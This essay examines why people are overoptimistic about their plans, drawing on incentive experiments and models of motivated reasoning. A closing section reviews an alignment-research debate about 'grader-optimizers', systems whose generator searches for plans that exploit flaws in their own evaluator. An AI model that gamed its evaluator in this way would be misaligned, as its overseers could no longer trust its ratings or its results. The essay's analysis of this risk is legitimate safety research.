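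If Anna's proposal fails, she will tend to put it down to bad luck, while Ben will think she should have written a bold one. Van den Steen also derives this pattern from the model, in which people blame outside factors for their failures and credit their own choices for their successes. *Skill or Luck?* (2002), an earlier working paper by Van den Steen, adds that such biases make it harder for people to learn from experience. This pattern gives another reason why the academic blames last weekend on her in-laws, since someone who honestly thought her plan was good would look for an outside cause when it failed.

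The model also predicts that people will be more optimistic about their own actions than observers are, as Buehler and colleagues found. The model depends heavily on the assumption that people start with different beliefs and keep them. If Anna thought Ben disagreed because he had seen different evidence, she should take his opinion into account and become less confident. In Van den Steen's model, she thinks he is mistaken, so she stays as confident as before.

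The model fits optimism bias better than it fits the planning fallacy in the narrow sense. Anna is overoptimistic by Ben's standards, but her 60% is consistent with everything she believes. The academic's forecast for this weekend, however, conflicts with her own belief that she has never got past the first job or two. People who start with different beliefs may disagree about whether her plan is good, but that doesn't explain why she disregards a record she accepts.

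### Tasks with no alternatives

The main objection to the selection view is that people also underestimate how long a task will take when they haven't chosen it over another. If there is only one plan and errors average zero, the optimizer's curse produces no bias, but the thesis students took an average of about 22 days longer than their best guesses.

A defender of the view can reply that people select among different ways of carrying out a single plan. A student might imagine writing the discussion before the results, working through the holidays, or getting comments back within two days, and then base the forecast on whichever schedule looks fastest. That forecast would tend to be too optimistic, as with the research group's ten ideas.

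The reply is coherent, but it works only if the errors in the different schedules are largely independent. Suppose each student compared ten schedules that would really take equally long, which is the most favourable case for the selection view. If the errors were independent and normal, the average delay would be 1.54 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 14 days would produce a delay of 22 days. Errors of that size seem plausible for a thesis. But the same student, supervisor and unfinished analysis appear in every schedule, so the errors should be strongly correlated. A correlation of 0.9 would multiply the average delay by √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32. To produce the same 22-day delay, the standard deviation would then have to be 44 days, which is longer than the 34 days the students expected, on average, to need in total.

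Newby-Clark and colleagues found that students based their forecasts on the first story they wrote and disregarded the later, more pessimistic ones. This would happen if the students had already compared several schedules in their heads and kept the fastest, but also if they had simply used the first schedule that came to mind. An experimenter could learn more by having some students forecast from a single schedule and others draw up ten and choose one, then checking whether the second group was more overoptimistic.

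### Selection without search

To the extent that the selection view is right, people end up with overrated plans even though nothing steers them towards such plans. The research group could come up with its ten ideas at random, and the one that looked best would still run late. Some economists suspect that selection also partly explains overruns on public projects, without anyone having lied.

One way to tell selection from search is to examine the plans people don't choose. If selection is the only problem, a planner's estimates are right on average across all the plans considered, and the rejected ones tend to be better than they looked. If planners come up with plans that exploit their own judgement, even a plan picked at random from the whole list should be overrated, though a general tendency to overrate plans could have the same effect. The unbiased forecasts for single products in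 *From Noise to Bias* fit the selection view, but the experimenters supplied those products, so the participants' own search for options couldn't affect the list.

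## The view that wanting a plan to work bends the forecast

The academic with the briefcase wants to finish the grant application by Sunday night, and on the motivational account this wish makes her forecast too hopeful. This differs from neglecting past cases or picking an overrated plan from several, which people can do without caring how the work turns out. If the account is right, people should become more overoptimistic when they have more to gain from finishing early, even if the task and their record stay the same.

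### Rewards for finishing early

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Heather MacDonald looked for this effect in 1997 among people filing tax returns, some of whom expected a refund and so had a reason to file early. According to a review reproduced in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, people expecting a refund predicted they would file about 11 days earlier than the others predicted, but they filed only about two days earlier.

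The researchers couldn't hand out refunds at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Byram (1997) avoided this problem in an experiment in which 66 people read the folding instructions for an origami figure, forecast how long they would take and then folded it. Byram paid a random half of them by speed. They got $4 for matching the fastest quarter of a comparison group and less for slower times, while the others got $3 however long they took. Those paid for speed expected to be much faster than the others, but on average they took exactly as long.

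The result was less clear in a master's thesis that Buehler supervised, MacDonald's (1995) *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*. MacDonald had 120 students make short words out of the letters of long ones. After two timed rounds, they forecast their time for another. Some could win $4 by beating their original time by two minutes, or $2 by beating it by one. MacDonald told half of the students how long their earlier rounds had taken. Within that half, the students offered money for speed gave shorter forecasts, but they also worked faster.

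| Task and reward | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return, refund expected | 27.6 days before deadline | 15.2 days before deadline |
| Tax return, no refund expected | 16.9 days before deadline | 12.9 days before deadline |
| Origami, paid for speed | 6.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| Origami, flat payment | 10.1 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| Word puzzle, paid for speed | 5.0 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
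| Word puzzle, not paid for speed | 7.7 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

(The tax figures are medians and the others are averages. The word puzzle figures are for the informed students.)

The origami experiment is the best evidence for the motivational account. People paid a flat amount were about right on average, though their median forecast was a minute too short. The reward for speed made forecasts much too short without making anyone noticeably faster. In the word puzzles, the reward had no clear effect on the gap between forecast and result. It also didn't clearly change the forecasts of the students who didn't know their earlier times.

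In an earlier experiment with the same kind of puzzle, MacDonald offered $25 to the three fastest students and $25 to the three with the most accurate forecasts. The speed prize had no detectable effect, but it's hard to conclude much from this because students offered it didn't clearly rate finishing early as more important than the others did. Students who could win the accuracy prize underestimated their times by about two minutes, while the rest were roughly right. Their forecasts were similar to everyone else's, but they worked more slowly, perhaps because they felt less pressure to hurry.

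Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald also ran a word puzzle study in 1997, but accounts differ on what it rewarded. According to the review reproduced in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, people offered a reward for speed underestimated their time by 9%, and people not offered one overestimated by 5%. According to the paper's own summary, the reward was for accuracy. People offered it forecast an average of 5.8 minutes and the others forecast 4.1, while both groups took about 5.5 minutes. Either result would fit the motivational account, but it would be unwise to rely much on the study without knowing whether the researchers rewarded speed or accuracy.

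### What a shorter forecast means

Even when a reward clearly shortens forecasts, wishful thinking isn't the only possible reason. People paid for speed can reasonably expect to be faster because they will try harder, but they may overestimate how much trying harder helps. An origami figure, for example, has a fixed number of folds, and a beginner who hurries may have to redo some of them. Observers with no stake in the result could make the same mistake, so an experimenter could ask them to forecast the times of people paid for speed. If the observers were just as overoptimistic, the folders' wishes wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

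People may also state a goal when asked for a forecast. MacDonald cites a study by Henry (1994), which found that when pay depends on doing well, people treat a question about how they will do as a question about how well they aim to do. The informed students in the word puzzle experiment knew what time would win them $4, so some may have given that time. The uninformed students had no target time, which might explain why the reward did not change their forecasts.

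MacDonald also recounts Byram's finding that people lowered their estimates of how long a task would take when they came to the laboratory and had to do it. Their first estimates, made without knowing whether they would have to do the task, were already too low. Byram suggested that people facing a long and tedious task want to believe it will be short. This finding hints at wishful thinking more clearly than the paid experiments do, because nobody had offered these people money or a target to aim for.

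### Whether a wanted outcome seems likelier

If wishes distort forecasts in general, they should do so even for events that people can't influence, where effort and goals don't affect the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments that had varied how much people wanted such an outcome. Much of the popular evidence for wishful thinking doesn't come from experiments of this kind. In 1932, for example, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the presidential election, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But people might have favoured a candidate because they thought he would win, or their friends and newspapers might have influenced both their hopes and their expectations.

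Most of the experiments used games of chance. In a classic one by Marks (1951), children drew from packs of cards after learning what share of each pack were picture cards. When only one card in ten was a picture, nearly half said they expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Irwin (1953) found a much smaller effect in students. Across all the packs, they expected the marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% of the time when it lost them.

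Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of adults who had to predict whether something would happen. The odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't, enough to raise the share of people predicting it from 50% to 69%. But when people judged how likely an outcome was, wanting it made almost no difference on average. The mean effect across nine samples was 0.01 standard deviations, and half of the individual results went in the pessimistic direction. In more natural settings, they found a small effect on judged likelihood, of 0.20 standard deviations, but from only five samples.

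A person can predict the outcome they want without thinking it more likely. If half the cards in a deck are marked, "marked" and "unmarked" are equally likely to be right, so the person may as well predict the outcome they hope for. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) ran five experiments that supported this explanation, which they call biased guessing.

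Biased guessing could affect forecasts of when a task will end. A student who thinks Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are about equally likely has to name one of them, and might say Tuesday because they would like to finish by then. But biased guessing doesn't explain why the students studied by Buehler and colleagues also greatly overestimated their chances of meeting the dates they gave.

The larger difficulty is that planners have some control over what happens. Krizan and Windschitl left such cases out because wanting something can make it more likely. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and is right to take the extra training into account when predicting the result. So the weak results for cards and coloured beads don't rule out wishful thinking about one's own work, but they make it risky to assume that wishes raise expectations in general and therefore raise them in planning.

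Small prizes may also give people only a weak desire for an outcome. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) studied American football fans, who already cared which team won. In each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the result of every game and were paid for accuracy. The 386 fans who completed at least 14 weekly surveys picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time, but those teams won half of their games.

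As the season went on, the fans' predictions for their favourite team tracked its results more closely, but the fans were still as overoptimistic after four months as after four weeks. Good forecasters can be biased in this way. The thesis students knew roughly who would be slow but expected everyone to finish too soon. The academic might likewise learn to tell a bad weekend from a good one and still expect too much of both.

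After Massey and colleagues allowed for team quality, bookmakers' expectations and fans' familiarity with each team, fans were still about 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for their favourite team. They were also more likely to predict a win in weeks when they said they wanted one more. But the study did not assign fans their teams, and fans rated how much they wanted the win only after predicting the result, so the prediction itself may have raised their hopes. Because these analyses used predictions of who would win, biased guessing could also account for some of the effect in close games. The study is good evidence that strong wishes go with lasting optimism, but weaker evidence that they cause it.

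### A model of how the wish gets in

None of these experiments shows how a wish would come to affect a plan. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who writes about how the brain might work, suggests a mechanism in *Valence & Beliefs*, though the model is theoretical.

This view starts from the fact that wishful thinking has limits. Nobody spends all day opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding cash. Byrnes thinks this is because the brain learns about the world by predicting sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. People who open an empty wallet therefore learn that it is empty, even if they hoped otherwise. But people choose where to look and what to think about, so their wishes can influence which facts they learn from.

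Byrnes uses the word valence for how attractive or unattractive a thought is. The brain builds on thoughts with positive valence and discards those with negative valence to try others. Suppose someone wants to open a coconut and doesn't know how. They keep the open coconut in mind and look for a beginning that could plausibly lead to it. Byrnes assumes that a thought's valence is roughly the sum of its parts' valences, so the attractive ending makes every half-formed idea along the way more attractive, and the person carries on until they find a plan that seems likely to work.

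Now suppose someone has designed a widget and tries to work out how it might fail. They have to keep in mind the widget breaking, which would be embarrassing and mean a lot more work. This time the imagined ending makes every idea along the way unpleasant, so they are likely to stop at the first excuse, or not to start at all. They end up with a detailed story of success and hardly any stories of failure, and if they judge the widget by what they have thought of, they will overrate it.

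People may also learn to avoid the whole process. Someone who has noticed that taking a good objection seriously often leads to doubt will find the objection itself unappealing, and so may not read it closely. The academic has had plenty of Fridays to learn that thinking about interruptions spoils her evening, so she doesn't need to discover it this weekend.

The think-aloud recordings by Buehler and colleagues fit this model, since the students hardly ever mentioned what might go wrong. But the recordings fit the view that planners neglect past cases equally well, because a plan describes the work and not the interruptions. The experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues are harder to explain with Byrnes's model. Students could write detailed worst-case stories when asked, so the unpleasantness didn't stop them, but they ignored these stories when they forecast. The model explains why people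 don't come up with such stories unprompted, but it doesn't by itself explain why the stories have so little effect once written.

Byrnes gives anxious rumination as a counterexample to the model. A parent whose child is late home may imagine an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, although they want none of these things. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention. The anxious feeling keeps forcing related thoughts on the parent, so when they discard one unpleasant thought, another replaces it. This seems plausible, but it makes the model harder to test. Unless researchers can tell beforehand which kind of attention is at work, they can explain someone who dwells on success by the main mechanism and someone who dwells on failure by the exception.

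Byrnes also points out that hardly anyone deceives themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Perhaps the academic doesn't learn from her Mondays in the same way because a bad forecast does her so little harm. She would have had much the same pile of work even if she had predicted it correctly. If this is right, people should be more realistic when the forecast itself matters, for example when they have to book a non-refundable train ticket for the hour they expect to finish.

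Byrnes notes that people sometimes want to fail, like a small child who makes a show of being unable to pick up a bowl after an adult has told them to do it alone. The model therefore predicts that an employee who hopes to get out of a task will find it easy to think of everything that could go wrong, and forecast that it will take a long time. This prediction is fairly distinctive, because if planners merely neglect past cases, it shouldn't matter whether they want to do the task. To test it, an experimenter would have to make sure that the employee believed the forecast and wasn't just using it as an excuse.

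### Whether optimism is worth its cost

Some economists argue that a planner may be better off with a mistaken forecast. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker set out the general idea in "Optimal Expectations" (2005), and *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* applies it to tasks. In the model, people care both about how unpleasant their work is today and about how unpleasant they expect it to be tomorrow. A person who believes there is little left to do feels better now but plans the work badly. The optimal belief is the one that gives the highest average well-being over the whole task.

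Suppose the academic finds on Saturday that her first batch of work will take six hours, and the second will in fact take six more. She can divide the twelve hours between the two days as she likes. In the model, the unpleasantness of a day's work is half the square of the hours worked, so long days are disproportionately bad and the best plan is to work six hours each day.

| What she believes about the second batch | Hours on Saturday | Hours on Sunday | Unpleasantness as it seems on Saturday | Unpleasantness on Sunday | Average |
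|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes six hours | 6 | 6 | 18 + 18 = 36 | 18 | 27 |
| It takes two hours | 4 | 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 32 | 24 |

If she believes the second batch will take two hours, she thinks she has eight hours of work and does half of it on Saturday. She then has a miserable Sunday. The work is more unpleasant in total, at 40 instead of 36, but she has enjoyed a Saturday without much dread, and the average is better. Two hours is the best underestimate for her, because with a lower one the extra misery on Sunday would outweigh the extra comfort on Saturday.

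This example assumes that by Sunday she no longer minds how hard she worked on Saturday. If she still minds Saturday's work as much as Sunday's, she also benefits from remembering an easy Saturday, and her best belief is that the second batch will take no time.

In this model, rewards for speed make forecasts more overoptimistic and rewards for accuracy make them less so. Byram's origami results fit the claim about speed, but the accuracy prize in MacDonald's first experiment had the opposite of the predicted effect. The economists also argue that people will be overoptimistic in the laboratory only if they gain from finishing early. In another experiment by Byram, people who could leave as soon as they had built a computer stand expected to take 48 minutes and took 76.

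The model also accounts for people who set themselves deadlines. Before they start, they are more realistic and expect to put the work off, so they choose a deadline that will force them to do more of it early. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) gave people three proofreading exercises to do within three weeks. Those given weekly deadlines found the most errors and earned the most, those who set their own deadlines came second, and those with only a final deadline did worst. But the academic doesn't seem much like a planner who is most realistic before starting, because she is most hopeful on Friday, before she has opened the briefcase.

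It is also unclear how anyone would arrive at the most beneficial amount of optimism. The economists calculate it from the true amount of work, which the academic doesn't know, or at least doesn't believe. She might settle on a comfortable forecast by trial and error over many weekends, keeping the thoughts that make her feel better. That would be close to Byrnes's mechanism, but it wouldn't ensure that the relief she feels on Saturday outweighs her misery on Sunday, so people could easily end up more optimistic than is good for them.

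### Whether optimistic forecasts speed up the work

Optimism might also help by making people work harder. MacDonald reviews research in which people with specific, difficult goals did better than people who only had to do their best, partly because they put in more effort and chose better strategies. If a forecast works like a goal, the academic may get more done by expecting to finish everything than by expecting to finish two jobs, even though her forecast would be wrong.

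This conflicts with the economists' model, in which the academic does less on Saturday because she thinks Sunday will be easy. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether she treats her forecast as a target or as evidence that there isn't much to do.

The evidence that optimistic forecasts speed people up is weak. The people whom Byram paid for speed gave shorter forecasts but were no faster on average, and taxpayers expecting refunds gained about two days when they had expected to gain 11. MacDonald also cites an experiment by Henry and Sniezek (1993), in which rewards for finding facts in an almanac raised people's forecasts of how well they would do but not their performance. The informed students in the word puzzle experiment did speed up when they stood to win money, but the money could have motivated them to work faster regardless of their forecasts.

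These experiments changed both the reward and the forecast. To isolate the effect of optimism, a researcher would need to give everyone the same reward and change only what they expect, for example by randomly telling some people that the puzzle usually takes four minutes and others that it takes seven. Optimism could have helped even someone who finished late, because a person who forecast three days and took five might have taken six with a realistic forecast.

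### Forecasts meant to impress

People may give optimistic forecasts they don't believe in order to impress others. A student who tells a researcher that the essay will be done by Wednesday sounds organised, and an employee who promises a report by noon sounds keen. In one experiment, people who made their forecasts anonymously didn't show the optimistic bias. If the wish to impress explains most of the planning fallacy, people's private judgement may be fine, and only what they tell others is too hopeful. Someone who deliberately understates a forecast to win funding would be doing the same thing with more money at stake.

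The main evidence against this comes from the second study by Buehler and colleagues, whose students were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their forecasts. But someone who wants to look ambitious might still give an early date, because it makes a good impression now and finishing school work a few days late isn't very embarrassing. So the result counts against a wish to seem accurate more than against a wish to seem hardworking.

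The experiment with anonymous forecasts isn't decisive either. People may feel less committed to a forecast that nobody can trace to them, and so be less inclined to name a goal. In a better test, students would seal a forecast in an envelope that only they would open after finishing the work, and compare it with the date they gave the researcher. The football fans were overoptimistic all season, even though they had little to gain from false hope, because the results website listed them under names they had chosen and showed how much each had earned from accurate predictions. A wish to impress probably makes some forecasts more optimistic, but it can't easily explain the academic's forecast, which she makes alone.

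### Where the wish comes in

Of the explanations for human overoptimism, the motivational view comes closest to describing a search for errors in one's own judgement. In Byrnes's model, how good a thought feels determines which thoughts the person has next, so the reward from judging a plan steers which plans they come up with. If the academic began to enjoy finding flaws, she would start to think of burst pipes and missing references, and her plans would change along with her ratings. By contrast, someone who just neglects past cases would draw up the same plan whatever made them feel good, and the research group choosing among ten ideas could have come up with those ideas at random.

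In the coconut example, the person is looking for a plan that will open the coconut, and they drop ideas that seem implausible. Their mistake is to avoid thoughts that would expose a bad plan. So the academic's generator still isn't quite looking for plans that fool her. But over many weekends, avoiding such thoughts could have much the same effect as looking for those plans. The plans that leave her feeling best on Friday would be the ones whose problems she is worst at noticing, and she would have learned to produce more of them.

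A wish could also bias how people judge a plan, so that the academic draws up the same timetable but rates it too highly. Most of the incentive experiments can't show whether the wish changed the plan or the judgement of it, because the researchers recorded only the forecasts and not the plans behind them. MacDonald, however, asked the students what they had been thinking. In the second experiment, those paid for speed more often explained away their earlier times and expected to improve, while those paid for accuracy more often averaged their earlier times. This suggests that a reward can change what people consider as well as how they rate it. But the students wrote down these thoughts from memory after finishing the puzzle, and MacDonald found no such difference in the first experiment, where students spoke their thoughts aloud while forecasting.

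## The dispute among AI alignment researchers over human planning

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner published a series of essays arguing that people don't normally look for plans that fool their own judgement, and that AI developers shouldn't build systems that do. If he is right, the academic with the briefcase may well overrate her timetable, but she didn't go looking for one she would overrate. Several researchers replied that Turner drew the distinction in the wrong place, or that people fool themselves more often than he thinks.

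### Two children and a flawed evaluator

Turner was criticising AI designs that pair a generator with an evaluator and train the generator to seek high ratings. If the goal is to make diamonds, for example, the evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the generator searches for the plan with the highest prediction.

To explain what is wrong with this, Turner imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child. At first nobody can tell them apart, because both study and behave.

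The two children start to behave differently as they get cleverer. The mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so without realising it she slightly overrates any plan that takes her son near the gym. Evaluation-child notices this and starts to work a little less and hang around the gym a little more. Much later, he understands her judgement so well that he discovers she would rate a plan at 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, if it had him draw certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees. The symbols do nothing for his schoolwork, but they get him the high rating he wants. Value-child has no reason to draw them, because drawing them isn't working hard.

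This can happen even when the mother is absent, because evaluation-child consults his own mental model of her. The generator and the evaluator it exploits can therefore belong to the same mind.

Turner starts from the premise that any evaluator people know how to build will rate some bad plans very highly. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten actions to choose from at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, so a generator that searches widely enough will find some that exploit the evaluator's flaws. These can get higher ratings than any honest plan, so a capable agent whose only aim is a high rating will look for them. An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for such plans. If it can think about its own thinking, it has a reason to avoid them, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds.

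One objection to the premise about flawed evaluators is that evaluating a plan is usually easier than generating one. Turner answers that this stops being true when the generator knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to get past it. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand a generator as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that nobody would do so even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter than the generator.

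Some readers took Turner to be objecting to any use of an evaluator, so in December 2022 he clarified what he meant by a grader-optimizer. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he isn't a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. He would then gladly accept a plan that seemed wonderful when he considered it but was no fun to carry out.

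### What Turner claims about people

Turner thinks that people are more like value-child than evaluation-child. He makes several separate claims about them, which need different kinds of evidence.

He says that people consider only a handful of plans and overrate them only slightly. He seems to consider three at most in a typical planning session, and thinks that most of the planning happens in the habits of thought that bring those three to mind. If he is choosing between three research directions and is grumpy while thinking about the second, he may wrongly reject it. That mistake would do some harm, but he doesn't expect it to kill him.

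Turner also claims that reflective people try not to fool themselves, because deciding what to think about is a decision like any other. He illustrates this with value-child's first day back at school. The boy's friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays he will daydream about it in his maths class. The boy now cares about working hard, so he feels an urge to get away, and asks one of them about a homework problem to change the subject.

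Finally, he claims that people want to be happy, not to get a high rating from an internal judge of happiness. He thinks their generators have therefore learned to produce plans that lead to happiness rather than plans that trick the judge.

Turner doesn't think people need flawless values for any of this. One student may care slightly more about grades and practise test-taking tricks, while another cares more about learning and forgets a quiz because she is absorbed in a physics book. Both will probably do well at school. Another researcher suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that the boy could make this terrible mistake, but said he would have stumbled on the plan while trying to work harder, not while looking for a way to fool himself.

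Research on the planning fallacy supports some of these claims better than others. People seem to consider few plans, or at least the students who wrote several stories about an assignment based their forecasts on the first one. Whether their errors are small depends on the comparison. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected, which is a lot by most standards but trivial compared with the error in the blackboard symbols example.

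The claim about reflection is less well supported. Value-child foresees that he will be distracted and acts to prevent it, whereas only 3% of students' remarks in the think-aloud study concerned what might go wrong. Turner may be right that people don't want to fool themselves, but they can only avoid it if they notice when they are about to. The claim about how the generator developed is the hardest to check, and much of the later argument depended on it.

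### Dangerous ideas and grant proposals

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, objected that people often fall for terrible ideas. They get scammed, join cults and adopt crazy ideologies, even though they search in the limited, reflective way that Turner describes. Turner replied that in most of these cases somebody else had worked to make the idea persuasive. Dai thought this was true of some cases, perhaps including Scientology, but that many strange religions, ideologies and philosophies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and so come across at least as many dangerous ideas.

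When Turner asked for evidence, Dai pointed to Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose members killed themselves in 1997, and to the episodes in *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, a nineteenth-century book about manias. Turner conceded that people sometimes fall for such ideas and said he now thought dangerous ideas were more common than he had believed. He added that major religions may have become persuasive without anyone intending it, because the versions that convinced people were the ones that spread. But he didn't think this affected his main point, which was about agents that look for flaws in an evaluator.

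Dai's examples are a good reason to doubt that people's errors are always small, but they are weaker evidence about how people search. When millions of people think about the meaning of life, a few will come up with an idea that is both persuasive and disastrous, and those few end up in history books. This could happen even if nobody's thinking was drawn towards the flaws in their own judgement. The planning fallacy is much milder, but it shows up in ordinary students doing ordinary work, so it is better evidence of how people typically plan.

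Dai also described how planning seems to him. The more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also to be fooled by a bad one. He can respond by choosing more carefully where and how widely to search, or by improving his judgement so that he can safely search more widely. He asked whether someone who did both, and ended up considering very many plans, would not simply be a grader-optimizer.

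Turner said no, because such a person would still be searching for the sake of the result. They wouldn't be keen for someone to hand them the plan they would rate highest of all possible plans. They might want to read it out of curiosity, but they wouldn't want to judge it and carry it out.

This gives a rough test. If someone offered the academic the timetable that would feel most convincing to her on a Friday, and explained that this was its only merit, she would surely turn it down. But her answer only shows what she wants when she thinks about it. She could refuse and still drift towards such timetables over the years.

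Dai also drew a comparison with grant-making, building on an analogy by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He noted that funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have to judge many proposals, and that some applicants may be trying to mislead them. The funders recognise this danger and try to make their evaluation harder to fool, and nobody concludes that grant-making is hopeless.

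Turner agreed that funders should do this, because some people already want status and power. But he thought someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who cared only about impressing the funder, especially if those applicants might become clever enough to work out how the funder decides.

The comparison only partly applies to a single person. An applicant whose project fails has still received the grant, whereas an academic who talks herself into taking home a full briefcase is left with the work on Saturday. Her generator therefore lacks an applicant's incentive to deceive, so if it does exploit her judgement, this must have developed in some other way, such as through habit.

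### An evaluator that distrusts itself

It is a little puzzling how anyone could try to improve their own judgement, or believe that they would misjudge some plans. If a plan seems excellent to me, I have only my own judgement to check it with.

Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, suggested a solution. He supposed that an agent is loyal to some ideal standard, which its evaluator roughly approximates. The agent can then use its evaluator to rate the plan "search through a huge number of plans and carry out the one you rate highest". If the evaluator takes its own flaws into account, it will predict that the search would find a plan that only looks excellent. It will therefore rate the search low, and the agent won't run it. The same agent would replace its evaluator with one that it expected to come closer to the ideal.

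Dai found this tempting but didn't know what his own ideal standard was, so he couldn't see what approximating it would mean. Instead, he thought he could be fooled because he had done things he later regretted and had seen other people do obviously crazy things. He tried to improve his judgement by looking for patterns in these mistakes, talking to other people and doing more philosophy. Turner didn't think an ideal standard was necessary either. In his view, a person is a large collection of learned influences on decisions, such as a tendency to look for food when hungry, and these influences can also steer people away from kinds of thinking they expect to go badly.

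Another participant proposed comparing what someone thinks of a plan beforehand with what they think of it afterwards. A person might expect to like coffee because a friend said so, and then find it disgusting. This comparison suits the planning fallacy because it needs no ideal standard. The academic judges the timetable on Friday and again on Monday, and can see that the two judgements differ.

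It also shows a limitation of Hebbar's safeguard, which depends on the evaluator using what it knows about its own flaws when it judges. In the narrow planning fallacy, people have that knowledge but don't use it. Hebbar's account could still be right about wide searches. If someone told the academic to draw up a thousand timetables and follow the one that felt best, she might well be suspicious of the winner. But she draws up only one, so nothing prompts her to be suspicious.

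Another participant asked Hebbar whether he had ever decided not to evaluate plans because he distrusted his judgement, rather than because he lacked time. The question also applies to people in general. If they consider few plans mainly because thinking is slow and tiring, they aren't doing it to guard against their own poor judgement, and they might consider many more if thinking became easier.

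### Whether brains grade plans

Byrnes initially thought Turner was wrong about people. He replied that human brains choose plans more or less by optimizing for the output of a grader, and that he didn't think anyone could build a generally intelligent AI that worked differently.

Turner strongly disagreed. He thinks people search locally, starting from ideas that come to mind and asking, for example, whether another hour of thought would be worthwhile. He guessed that searching every possible plan for the one a person's brain would rate highest would instead produce something useless, such as a plan that leaves the person twitching on the floor.

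Another commenter compared the brain to AI image generators that combine a model of what pictures normally look like with a second program that nudges each picture towards the requested subject. The brain might likewise start with plausible plans and nudge them towards the goal. If it looked only for the highest-scoring plan, regardless of plausibility, it would produce nonsensical plans.

Byrnes then suggested that Turner was really objecting to evaluators that are simple, never change, ignore whether a plan seems sketchy, and have to judge an enormous range of strange plans. People's evaluators are much better, since they learn from experience and a plan can simply feel wrong. Byrnes also argued that agents with graders, like those without, can tolerate imperfections. A grader that compared each plan with a billion remembered examples would work about as well if it lost a few of them.

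After they talked further, Turner concluded that their apparent disagreement had come from his own unclear writing. Byrnes also pointed out that it is almost a tautology that people do what feels to them like a good idea, but that this is easy to confuse with a different and usually false claim, that people think about how to make their own thoughts feel good and do whatever achieves that. He thought the second claim described hedonists. Turner expected to find something to disagree with in this, but didn't. When he reread his essay some time later, he still thought it had captured something about how agents, including people, think at least some of the time.

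Their agreement leaves out the possibility that the pleasantness of thoughts shapes a person's plans without the person intending it. The hedonist in Byrnes's example knows what they are after, but in his model of brainstorming, the pleasantness of a thought affects which thought comes next even if the person isn't aiming for pleasant thoughts. So the academic could sincerely care about finishing her grant application, and do only what seems like a good idea, while the feeling of a good plan gradually shapes which plans her generator produces.

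Turner's account may also fit habits better than deliberate planning. One critic imagined sending value-child to live with an indulgent grandmother on a tropical island, where he has to study alone with the sea outside and cake always on the table. The habits that kept him working at school don't help him there, but he can make hard work an explicit goal, look out for new distractions and invent rules for avoiding them. The critic thought that people are most effective when they pursue goals this way, though doing so can also turn kindness into a rigid ideology. Most studies of the planning fallacy ask for this sort of deliberate planning, so a theory of habits alone wouldn't cover them.

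### Where the few plans come from

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether considering only two or three plans makes anyone safer. Some non-random process has already chosen those plans from a vast number of possibilities, so how safe they are depends on how that process works.

The academic's timetable shows how much selection we can miss if we count only finished plans. Suppose drawing it up involves ten small choices, such as when to start on the proofs. For each choice she picks the option that looks fastest out of five. The options are equally good, and her estimates of the time they would take have independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. She will underestimate each chosen option by about 35 minutes on average, and the whole timetable by nearly six hours, though she would say she had considered only one plan. If she had instead drawn up three complete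 timetables without comparing options along the way, and picked the one that looked fastest, she would have underestimated it by only about 80 minutes on average.

This is still only a selection of errors, but it supports Shah's point.

Shah also doubted that Turner's example of a safe agent was different from a grader-optimizer. Turner had sketched a program for a diamond-seeking agent. The agent starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, predicts their consequences and accepts the first change that its evaluator rates as leading to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Shah observed that the changes seem to serve only to raise the evaluator's output, which is what Turner said a grader-optimizer does.

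Turner replied that improving a plan step by step isn't the same as looking for the highest possible rating, just as walking downhill isn't the same as searching the whole world for its lowest point. He admitted that he couldn't yet define the distinction satisfactorily, and tried to convey it through examples.

He then gave what seems to be a better answer, that the two agents would have different generators because they had learned from different experiences. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as rating the same plans differently, because one has spent years learning what helps animals and the other what helps a firm. Likewise, an agent that has learned by getting diamonds will tend to think of ways to get diamonds, while one that has learned by getting high ratings will know tricks for getting high ratings. The second agent might well think of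 studying the evaluator to find its weak points, but it would be surprising if the first did.

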